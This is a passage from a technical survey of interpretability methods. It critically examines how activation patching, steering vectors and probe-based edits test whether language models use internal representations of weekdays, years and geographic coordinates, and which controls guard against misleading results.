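So a gradient edit through a linear probe moves the activation along the reading direction, with the side effects described above. With a nonlinear probe, the direction can change during the edit, which also gives the edit more ways to reach the target probe output without producing an activation the model would have for a real city.

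### Straight lines and curves around the week

To go gradually from one state to another, we can follow either the straight line between them or the fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues define the two paths as

- straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the start and end along the curve, and s converts a position on the curve into an activation.

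An ideal weekday circle with a radius of 1 illustrates the difference. Neighboring days are 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so if Monday is at 0°, Tuesday is at 51°, Wednesday at 103° and Thursday at 154°. Monday's coordinates are (1, 0) and Thursday's are (−0.90, 0.43), so the midpoint of the line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the center.

| Share of the way from Monday to Thursday | Straight line: distance from center | Straight line: angle | Curve: angle |
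|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 0° |
| ¼ | 0.54 | 12° | 39° |
| ½ | 0.22 | 77° | 77° |
| ¾ | 0.54 | 143° | 116° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 154° | 154° |

Ordinary weekday prompts produce activations near the ring, so the middle of the straight line between two days is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything ordinary text produces. Training did not determine what the later layers should do with such an activation. The problem grows as the days get farther apart, because the midpoint moves closer to the ring's center. Its distance from the center is 0.90 of the radius for neighboring days and 0.62 for days two apart.

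Even if the later layers responded only to the angle, the straight line would distort a test of distance. The path would stay closest to Monday for its first 36 percent, then cover both Tuesday and Wednesday in the next 28 percent, whereas on the curve each of those two days gets a third of the path. An experimenter who used the straight line might mistake this distortion for evidence that the model barely distinguishes the days in between.

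Patching can also move an activation off the ring. If we take the first coordinate from Monday and the second from Wednesday, we get (1, 0.97), which is 1.4 from the center instead of 1. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a general version of this and find that several common methods produce activations outside the natural range. For a circle, we should therefore replace both coordinates together.

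Wurgaft and colleagues found that answers changed more smoothly along the curve than along a straight line, but the two methods differed in more than the path. Moving along the curve changed only the 64 retained components of each prompt's activation, whereas the straight-line method replaced the entire activation. A cleaner comparison would change the same components in both methods. The researchers also worked in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it, to see whether these would fall near the curve.

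### Where to intervene, and how hard

The natural place to change a city or a day is the last token of its name, because the model has processed the whole name by then. But attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and changing the original after that has little effect. In the weekday task of Engels and colleagues, the day was copied to the prompt's final token in layers 15 to 17, and the effect of changing the original faded over those layers. A failed intervention on the original at layer 25 would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the circle.

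In very early layers, the model may not yet have computed a song's release year from the tokens of its title, so there may be no year to change. Most experimenters try every layer. Modell tried 32 layers and 70 target years for each of 1,400 works, which took about 100 hours of GPU time. With so many attempts, it is safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report results on another.

A change close to the output tests less than an early one. In "Two days from Monday is", moving the state for "Monday" to Thursday early on should change the answer to Saturday, because the later layers still have to add two days. An answer of "Thursday" would count against the hypothesis. Near the end of the computation, the activation at the final token mostly holds the answer. The model then scores every token by comparing this activation with that token's weights, so pushing the activation toward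 "Saturday" comes close to choosing the answer by hand. If "Friday" and "Saturday" have similar weights, the answers may change in calendar order although no earlier step used that order.

Wurgaft and colleagues worked at the last token in layer 28 of 32, so that the model would have finished forming the structure. They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly rather than intermediate steps. The shift from representing the inputs to representing the answer can be quite abrupt. In the same model, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*) could swap the starting month at the final token almost perfectly just before the second half of layer 18, but their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it.

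The strength of an intervention matters most when we add vectors. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, note that small pushes can have almost no effect and large ones can make the output degenerate. Patching avoids this problem because the second prompt determines how far the activation moves. Moving along a fitted curve avoids it too, because the curve has a scale in days or years. An arbitrary α has no such scale, so we can't use it to test the distance prediction unless we work out how many degrees or years one unit of α corresponds to.

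Some published strengths are large, such as Modell's α = 100. φ(z) is an estimate of how far works from year z naturally lie from the average, so α = 1 would add a displacement of natural size. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s, but its activations were probably well outside the normal range.

Feucht and colleagues had to multiply their edits by 10 when they changed activations through probes for the sine and cosine of a number. They suggest that the edited features may not fully override later computation. Another possible reason is that they moved along probe directions rescaled to length 1. If the original w is short, this changes the probe's reading by less than intended, which is why the gradient formula above divides by ‖w‖².

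### Measuring the answers

The most direct measure is the probability of the target answer. For dates it makes sense to allow some tolerance, and Modell adds up the probabilities of all years within two years of the target. A related measure is the difference between the logits of the target and the original answer, where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the target's logit is higher by 2, the target is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. This difference can show a shift toward the target even when the top answer stays the same, but a target that is more probable than the original answer may still be less probable than a third answer.

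The shift in expected value uses the whole distribution. We multiply each possible year by its probability, add the results, and compare the total before and after the change. This picks up small movements and suits the distance prediction, but an average can hide how the probability is spread. If we push a song from 1970 toward 1990 and the model then gives 1970 and 2010 a probability of one half each, the expected year is 1990, even though the model gives that year zero probability.

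Sarfati and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They gave a small Llama model lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 300, then tried to steer its predictions for the next number toward a mean of 500. Steering in a straight line could bring the mean to 500, but it also spread the predictions much more widely. Steering along a fitted curve kept the spread closer to the original. The mean alone would not have shown this difference. For weekdays, an ordinary average makes no sense, because the average of Sunday and Monday depends on which day we start counting from.

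Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the language model gives exactly the answer the causal model predicts. It works best with prompts where rival explanations predict different answers. Feucht and colleagues give the example of patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April".

| What the patch replaces | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | June |
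| The starting month | December |
| The number of months | October |
| The finished answer | April |

If the model answers "December", we have good evidence that the patch replaced the starting month without changing the number of months. On ordinary questions, with no patch, the model was right 82 percent of the time when the number of months was twelve or less, so some failures after a patch may be mistakes it would have made anyway. Interchange accuracy counts "November" and "May" as equally wrong when the prediction is "December", so to test order or distance, we need to record how far off each answer was.

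## Controls, and how a positive result can mislead

A model can give the answer that a map predicts without using a map, or use one and still give a different answer. The right controls expose most of the wrong conclusions this can lead to.

### Damage

Suppose we push Madrid's activation toward the east and the model stops answering "Spain". We may have changed Madrid's longitude, or we may have just damaged the activation. Any large enough push takes it off-distribution, and the damage tends to show up as scattered, repetitive or garbled answers. The standard control is a push of the same length in a random direction. If that makes the answers just as bad, the result didn't depend on what the original direction means.

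In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used this control on facts such as "Paris is part of France". To change the answer to Germany, they subtracted a vector for "part of France" from the activation for Paris, added one for "part of Germany", and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, 56 percent of these edits succeeded, averaged over places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. When they used random vectors of the same length, 0.14 percent succeeded. The direction of the vectors clearly mattered, but the definition of success was lenient. In a related test, the target became the model's top choice only 31 percent of the time.

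A random direction is also a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so it barely affects what the later layers read. A fairer control is to push along a direction that carries some other information. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) used both controls in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* when they tried to make Mistral-7B produce weekday names. Without a push, the model gave weekday names a total probability of 5.0 percent. With pushes of the same length, a random vector raised this to 5.4 percent, a vector for months to 12.0 percent, and the vector for weekdays to 52.0 percent.

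An ablation should be compared with a control that changes the activation by the same amount. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed an eight-dimensional subspace associated with months, the probability of month names fell from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace had no effect, but that proves little, since such a subspace holds on average only 0.2 percent of the activation's squared length. So they also subtracted a random vector as long as the component they had removed from the month subspace. The probability was then 86.2 percent, which is much better evidence that the size of the change did not cause the original drop.

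Even an edit in a meaningful direction may have unintended effects. To measure these, Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to an item it should not have affected. For example, they might apply the France-to-Germany edit to a Japanese city that the model had placed correctly, and check whether the answer was still "Japan". They compared three ways of finding the vectors.

| How they found the vectors | Edits that succeeded | Other answers spoiled |
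|---|---|---|
| From a linear map between items and their categories | 56% | 21% |
| From a linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| From the average activation for each category | 16% | 6% |

The averages spoil the fewest answers and also succeed least often. They achieve about 2.7 successes for every spoiled answer, the same as the linear map, so they spoil fewer answers mostly because their effect is weaker. It would be better to compare the methods at strengths where they succeed equally often.

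This measure suits categories better than maps. If a model uses a map, an eastward push should move a Japanese city as well as a Spanish one, so a change in the Japanese city's answer would be evidence for the map. We should instead look for side effects in questions that don't depend on location, such as how to spell "Madrid", and in unrelated tasks. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, switched models' output from one language to another. In a small Qwen model, one push made 99.4 percent of the characters Chinese, against 2.7 percent for a random push of equal length. As an unrelated task, Srivastav gave steered models 200 school science questions, and counted wrong answers separately from answers in an unusable format. Steering could leave performance intact, but strong or badly placed pushes caused failures.

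### Word promotion

Some vectors raise the probability of a group of words regardless of the question. If a vector that pushes Madrid toward Naples makes the model answer "Italy", we should check that the same vector doesn't also produce that answer when we ask which country Tokyo is in, or what Madrid's most famous dish is.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested their month vector in sentences that call for a weekday. Each prompt gave a sentence with an unrelated noun in place of the weekday, then repeated it without the last word, as in "The class meets on lamp. The class meets on". They added the vector to the noun's activation at twice its average strength for real month names. The probability of month names rose from 0.6 to 56.8 percent, while that of weekday names rose only from 5.0 to 8.7 percent.

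They present this as evidence that the effect persists across contexts. It is also a warning for anyone testing whether a model uses a calendar, because the vector produced months where months don't fit. However, the prompt no longer contained the weekday, so the vector had no strong correct answer to overcome. The prompt also invites repetition, so the model may have treated the noun as a month and copied it, which would be more interesting than blindly favoring certain words. In either case, the measure was the total probability of all twelve months, which can't be used to determine whether the model uses their order.

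Steered answers that appear in the right order don't rule out word promotion, because late-layer steering can produce a smooth sequence of answers whenever neighboring answers have similar output weights. A better check is to ask a question whose answer is not the promoted word. If steering moves Madrid 18° east on the model's internal map, Madrid should be farther east than Paris, so the answer to "Which is farther east, Madrid or Paris?" should change from "Paris" to "Madrid". A vector that only promotes "Italy" should not cause this change.

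### Dormant pathways

Patching a subspace can produce the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = 2·0 + x = x. The first hidden number is disconnected, since changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

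We run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in a value from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number unchanged.

1. The two runs' positions along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2. The whole difference comes from the disconnected number.
2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). This changes the dormant number as well as the disconnected one.
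3. The hidden numbers are now (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what it would be if the input had been 5, but this doesn't show that the network stores its input along v. The third number still holds the original input. The patch read the new value from a number that doesn't affect the output and wrote it into one that is normally 0.

Language models have many dimensions where this can happen. The small network in each layer expands the activation into a longer list of hidden numbers and then compresses the result. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on later computation.

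Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the small network in layer 8 contributes little. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal, once inside that small network and once in the residual stream just after layer 8. The figures below give the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, as intended.

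| What they patched | Inside the small network | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the small network, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part. Patching everything in that network made the model slightly more confident of the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers removed the part that can't be read by the three attention heads (parallel units that carry out a layer's attention) most responsible for the answer. They recommend working in the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it.

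In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction look wrong. In the tiny network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

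This calculation doesn't support the objection, because the remainder is only 0.45 long and the formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to that length. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so both remainders lie along the same line. The tiny network illustrates the problem well, but we can't use it to find out whether this check detects the problem.

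Wu and colleagues' more general argument holds up better. The earlier layers of a real network determine the directions in which its activations vary, and these directions can partly overlap with ones that later weights ignore. A correct direction may therefore have a disconnected part, so finding one is not enough to reject the direction. They regard the pathways that such patches activate as real features of the network and reject the word "illusion".

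Makelov and colleagues concede that the small network might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the small network's weights with random numbers. That seems to me the most informative result in the dispute, because a direction that exists whatever the weights are isn't evidence of what the model learned.

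The two groups also disagree about whether the patch inside the small network worked. It changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent would reduce the logits by about 50 percent without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much effect would be enough to change the answer. Experimenters should report both how often the answer changes and how much the logits change.

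### Too much freedom

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation that isolates one variable of a causal model, such as the starting month. If a network stores the month along a curve, there may be no rotation that isolates it cleanly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that allowing any reversible mapping instead makes the method trivial, because some such mapping will match almost any network to almost any algorithm. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

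An unrestricted mapping can work like a codebook. It might label the activation for "Two days from Monday is" as "start: Monday; add: 2". When we change "Monday" to "Thursday" in the label, the reverse mapping can turn the new label into any activation that makes the network answer "Saturday". The network doesn't have to represent days or add anything, because the mapping can match each label to an activation that produces the right answer.

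Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights and so could not do the task with Mary and John. Nonlinear mappings still reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent on these models. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the mapping may be informative even when its accuracy isn't.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but it assumes that the model stores the information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. For maps and calendars, I think it is more useful to restrict what information the search can use. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to the activations, and Modell fitted one to activations and years. Neither method chose its curve by testing which edits gave the desired answers, so the fitting did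 not guarantee that the edits would succeed.

If a search does use the model's answers, the test examples need to be very different from those used in the search. Sakata and colleagues used data from Europe, the Americas and Oceania to find their vectors for places, then tested them on Asia and Africa. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. It also helps to repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success with the trained model is only weak evidence about what that model learned.

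### Leaked answers

An edit can succeed because the experimenter has put the answer into it. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and searched for a separate direction for each pair. Patching along that direction made the model give the second landmark's location for the first. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair only has to encode the answer, "Rome". It may contain nothing about locations in general and would probably not work for any other pair.

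The same fault can affect edits that use coordinates. Suppose a probe reads the wrong location for Valencia from a model's activation, and we adjust the activation until the probe reads the true latitude and longitude. If the model then answers questions about Valencia more accurately, it may be using a map, or the edit may have given it the answer in some other form. The second explanation is possible because we computed the edit from the right answer and could adjust several thousand numbers. The next section describes an experiment on a model called GPT-Neo that has this problem.

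One control is to edit the coordinates toward false values as well as true ones. If the model uses the coordinates, an edit toward the location of Naples should make it answer as though Valencia were in Italy, just as reliably as an edit toward the true location makes it answer correctly. Another control is to compute the edit only from other cities, as in the test that shifts Seville and Valencia by the same amount, so that the edit can't contain the right answer for Valencia.

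The transfer prediction helps here too. If an edit to Valencia's longitude improves the stated longitude but not the time of solar noon, the edit may have inserted the longitude just before the output.

### When a real structure escapes the test

A model may use its map even if an intervention on that map fails. It may keep several copies of the same information, so that changing one has little effect, or have backups that are normally inactive. McGrath and colleagues (cited by Makelov and colleagues) found later components that take over when an earlier one is ablated. Changing all known copies together, or editing the same token in every layer as Sakata and colleagues did, makes it harder for a copy to restore the original answer.

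The information may also be spread over several components, so a search of one component at a time can miss it. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small for the position of the repeated name. No single head gave an interchange accuracy above 0 percent, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20 percent. The layer's whole attention output gave about 48 percent.

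The choice of layer matters just as much. In the small Qwen model, Srivastav could switch the output from English to Chinese mainly in layers 17 to 23, and the effect dipped around layer 12. Switching from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. A failure in one layer or direction is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Strength can also decide the result. Dalili and Mahdavi found the following total probabilities for month names in sentences that call for a month. A strength of 1 is the average for real month names.

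| Strength of the month vector | Probability of month names |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 78.7% |
| 4 | 83.0% |

An experimenter who stopped at a strength of 0.5 would have seen almost no effect. But stronger pushes are also more likely to do damage, so the controls have to use the same range of strengths.

Finally, an edit may fail because the vector is a poor one. In the larger Qwen model that Sakata and colleagues tested, a linear method identified the category of an organism 80 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the edits worked. They take such gaps as a sign that a model can encode information without using it. That is possible, but the gap may also come from the way the vectors were made. In their own comparison of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, vectors made from averages succeeded 16 percent of the time, and a better method raised this to 56 percent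 on the same test data. Testing only the averages would have greatly underestimated how much the model uses this information.

When changing the supposed map doesn't change the model's answer, the most useful control is an intervention that ought to work, such as replacing Madrid's whole activation with the one for Naples. If the model still answers "Spain", we are probably working in the wrong layer or at the wrong token, or the model is getting the answer from another copy of the information. If the answer does change, the earlier failure is evidence that the model doesn't use the map.

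### A checklist for published experiments

- Did the experimenters predict a specific new answer, and how often did the model give it?
- Did they try pushes of the same length in random directions and in directions that carry other information?
- Did they measure what else changed, including performance on unrelated tasks?
- Does the effect appear in questions whose correct answer is not the word that the vector might promote?
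- Did they work in the residual stream, and does replacing the whole activation have a similar effect?
- How much freedom did the search have, did it use the model's answers, and does it fail on a model with random weights?
- Could the edit contain the correct answer, and do edits toward false values work equally well?
- If the result is negative, did they try several layers and strengths, and show that some intervention at the same place can change the answer?

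## Testing the coordinates of places

Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read latitude and longitude from a model's activations. In the same year, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried changing the activations. They worked with two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts the next token, while DeBERTa-v2 has 1.5 billion and was trained to fill in hidden words. Their cities came from the hundred countries with the most entries in a public database. They added each city's district to its name to distinguish, for example, London in England from London in Ontario.

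Distances between countries inside the model matched distances on the ground only weakly, with Kendall's τ averaging 0.20 to 0.21, about as weak as BERT's match for colors. Small neural networks predicted a city's coordinates more accurately than linear probes did, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found almost no difference between the two methods in Llama-2.

Some of the probes minimized squared error in degrees, which treats 179° east and 179° west as 358° apart although they are neighbors. Others minimized distance on the globe. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ and a sphere of radius r, that distance is

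d = 2r arcsin √(sin²((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((λ₁ − λ₂)/2)).

To move a city, Chen and colleagues used gradient edits through these probes, either toward the city's true coordinates or away from them.

### An added classifier

The first experiment measured the answers of a separate classifier rather than the models' own. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations, then edited the activations partway through the model. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the edits moved cities closer to their true coordinates, and fell as they moved cities away. Random noise made no difference. In one set of edits toward the true coordinates, the right country's logit rose by 0.122 on average, which raises its probability relative to any country with an unchanged logit by about 13%.

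This result has the leak described in the previous section, since a city's true coordinates nearly determine its country. The classifier was also trained separately from GPT-Neo. It learned which features of the last layer go with which country, but GPT-Neo might not use those features to predict words.

Editing toward false coordinates avoids the leak, and Chen and colleagues tried this on a few cities. When they moved Tokyo toward Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo, the classifier's logits rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea. There is no reason to expect damage alone to favor South America, so this is the best evidence in the experiment. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's top answer.

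They also found that edits through the globe-distance probe raised accuracy for DeBERTa-v2 by 0.025 more than edits through the squared-error probe. They conclude that the models encode something about the real geometry of the Earth. But the squared-error probes may just have been worse, and edits through a worse probe should work less well whatever geometry the model encodes. In GPT-Neo, a squared-error probe mixed up the cities of China and Japan.

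### GPT-Neo's next word

The second experiment tested GPT-Neo itself. Each prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the name in layer 12, edited it in 80 steps, put it back and ran the remaining layers.

| Change in | Toward the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.496 |
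| Share of cities with the right country in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.698 |
| Logit of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Moving cities toward their true coordinates corrected about two answers in a thousand. The gain was statistically significant over 100 repetitions, but that only means it was unlikely to be zero.

It is hard to accept Chen and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, so that better coordinates had little to add. Accuracy fell by 0.496 to nearly zero in the other condition, so it must have started at about 0.5, with GPT-Neo naming the wrong country for about half the cities. A model that relied on its map should have improved when misplaced cities were corrected. This is close to the test proposed earlier for Valencia, and the result looks more like what a lookup table would produce. It could have other causes, such as GPT-Neo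 placing many of those cities roughly correctly but failing at a later step. To check this, we would need to know whether accuracy rose more for the cities that the probe had badly misplaced.

The large drop doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses a map either, because we would also expect it from damage. The two pushes can differ greatly in length even though each takes 80 steps. With a linear probe and squared error, each step toward the target multiplies the remaining error by 1 − c, and each step away multiplies it by 1 + c, where c depends on the probe and the step size. If c is 0.05 and the error starts at 5°, 80 steps toward the target reduce it to 0.08°, but 80 steps away increase it to 248°. The push away is then about 50 times as long, and it can end at coordinates that don't exist. Other probes and error measures would give different numbers, but an edit toward the target can only reduce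 the error to zero, while an edit away can keep increasing it.

A random push of the same length would have helped to show whether the drop came from lost geography or from damage to the model. Chen and colleagues report the effect of random noise on the classifier but not on the next word. They also don't report which countries replaced the right ones. If cities pushed east had ended up in countries farther east, the drop would support the claim that the model uses its map, whereas scattered answers would suggest damage. They leave the effect on tasks unrelated to geography for future work. Williams's separate objection to their measure of success concerns whether the task is about the world or only about text.

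For the model's own behavior, then, the experiment establishes an effect and none of the other four predictions.

### Asking for the number

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested order, which the next-word experiment on GPT-Neo had not. They asked questions with numerical answers, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and "What is the longitude of Tegernsee?", and shifted the activations by varying amounts to see whether the models' answers rose and fell accordingly. They used Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B.

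For each property, they collected activations for 1,000 well-known people or places, along with the number the model gave as its answer. They then applied partial least squares, which finds directions along which the activations vary together with the answers. Principal component analysis does not use the answers. If X is the table of activations and y the column of answers, after subtracting each column's average, the first direction is proportional to Xᵀy. The method then subtracts what that direction accounts for and repeats the process to find each further direction.

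This procedure improves on the gradient edits in two ways. Modell uses the same formula, Xᵀy, for his writing vectors, so the first direction should avoid the side effects of pushing along a probe's reading direction, though it still includes whatever tends to accompany the property. Because y holds the model's answers instead of the true values, the edits can't add facts that the model didn't have.

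Heinzerling and Inui then took 100 new people or places for each property and added a multiple α of one direction to their activations. They tried 80 values of α, covering the range of ordinary activations along that direction. They edited five neighboring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, so that other copies of the information wouldn't undo the change. The layers were centered 30 percent of the way up the model, early enough that the edit wasn't simply setting the output word.

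The score was Spearman's rank correlation between α and the answer. It is 1 if the answers always rise with α and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The results below are for the larger Llama 2 model.

| Property | R² when reading the answer from activations | Directions needed for 95% of that R² | Rank correlation after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 | 0.84 |
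| Population | 0.79 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 | 0.55 |

Elevation was the hardest property to read with a probe, but editing it moved the model's answers up and down in order most reliably. Longitude was much easier to read, but the model's answers followed those edits least well. Latitude could be read about as well as longitude, with an R² of 0.82. So we can't predict from a good probe score how well an edit will work, even within one model and with one method.

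Longitude's low score may have causes other than a poor map. Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, so no straight direction can keep all longitudes in order. It was also spread over more directions than the other properties, and Heinzerling and Inui moved along only one at a time, which they consider probably too simple. To choose the layers and tokens to edit, they tested birth years in the smaller Llama 2 model, where the best setting gave a correlation of 0.99, and used that setting for everything else. A search for the best setting for longitude might have given a higher score.

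### Order without distance

Answers can be badly spaced even when their rank correlation is high. Karl Popper was born in 1902, and these are some of the birth years the larger Llama 2 model gave for him after edits along the first and fifth directions.

| Push, as a share of the maximum | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
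| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The years are in almost perfect order along the fifth direction, but a full push forward changes the model's answer for Popper's birth year by 110 years, and an equal push backward changes it by 22. The model answers 1619 after a medium push along the first direction and 1815 after a larger one.

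The results were more extreme for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany. The unedited model gave 40,000. The smallest push upward raised its answer to 10 million, the next ones to 1.3 billion, and pushes of half the maximum or more to 7.5 billion, roughly the Earth's population. The rank correlation was again 0.98.

Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the jumps come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from how often certain numbers appear in its training data. The measure may also exaggerate the jumps, because it records only the model's final answer and misses smooth changes in the probabilities. As they stand, the results for birth year support order and count against distance. The results for longitude support order only weakly, and the rank correlation can't test distance.

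### Side effects or transfer?

To see how specific the edits were, Heinzerling and Inui pushed along the direction for one property and asked the model about another. Pushing along the birth-year direction moved the stated year of death the same way, with a correlation of 0.68. A model with a timeline should do this, since people born later usually die later, so the result supports the transfer prediction.

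But properties with no such connection also changed. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the property an edit was meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the larger model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low scores for longitude and population, so it probably comes from a different calculation. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses one subspace for small and large numbers of every kind, while the larger one also has subspaces for particular properties.

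A vector that makes every number bigger will raise a stated longitude in the right order without moving the place on the model's internal map. This is a numerical form of word promotion. We can rule it out by asking for a number that should fall. If we push Madrid east, its stated distance from Naples should shrink, but a vector that only promotes large numbers would make it grow.

### Swapping coordinates between cities

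*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tested whether researchers can change a language model's output for one attribute of a city without changing its output for the others. It used six attributes (country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude) of 800 cities, which Llama 2 7B usually gets right. In a typical test, researchers replace the part of Paris's activation that lies in the supposed longitude subspace with the corresponding part of Tokyo's. The model should then output Tokyo's longitude for Paris but still output French as the language spoken there.

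They found the subspaces with distributed alignment search and a version that also rewards leaving the other five attributes unchanged. These results are for cities that the search had not used.

| Attribute | What the search rewarded | Patches that gave the other city's value | Other attributes left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | The swap only | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| Latitude | The swap and isolation | 47.6% | 91.4% |
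| Longitude | The swap only | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| Longitude | The swap and isolation | 46.0% | 93.1% |

About half the patches produced a specific new value, so both coordinates partly meet the target prediction. That is better evidence than a fall in accuracy. However, the new value always came from another real city, and a lookup table would allow the same swap. The subspaces had between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, and the search didn't require cities to have any particular layout within them. Some prompts also use numbers that don't specify a position on a map, such as a latitude of 23 for Rio de Janeiro with no indication that the city is south of the equator.

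The benchmark counts a change of longitude as a success when it leaves the country and time zone unchanged. A test for an internal map should score this the opposite way, because if the model worked out time zones from an internal longitude, moving Paris to the longitude of Tokyo should change its time zone. With the isolating search, such attributes mostly didn't change. Huang and colleagues also found latitude and longitude hard to separate, though a map keeps them on separate axes. The high isolation score for longitude doesn't contradict this, because it averages over five attributes. If all the failures involved latitude, latitude would have changed in about 35 percent of cases.

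So at layer 16, where the experiments were done, Llama 2 seems to hold a city's coordinates as a pair of facts that can change while its country stays the same. This is evidence against a single map supplying all the answers at that layer. A map could still be used in earlier layers, since isolation of the country attribute improved from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. But the same improvement would occur if the early layers held only the city's identity and later layers looked up its facts one by one.

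Later work with this benchmark hasn't settled the question. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace in Llama 3 8B. The network picked highly similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. They warn that such a powerful search might insert information into the model instead of finding it there. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, dropped the coordinates and kept only country, continent and language.

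### Streets, rooms and invented cities

Modell fitted his probe to places in the United States but steered only release dates. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) edited spatial relations between objects. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and added vectors for relations like "left" and "behind". The model then named the intended relation 74.3 percent of the time overall, but only 5 percent of the time for "behind". The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would have passed.

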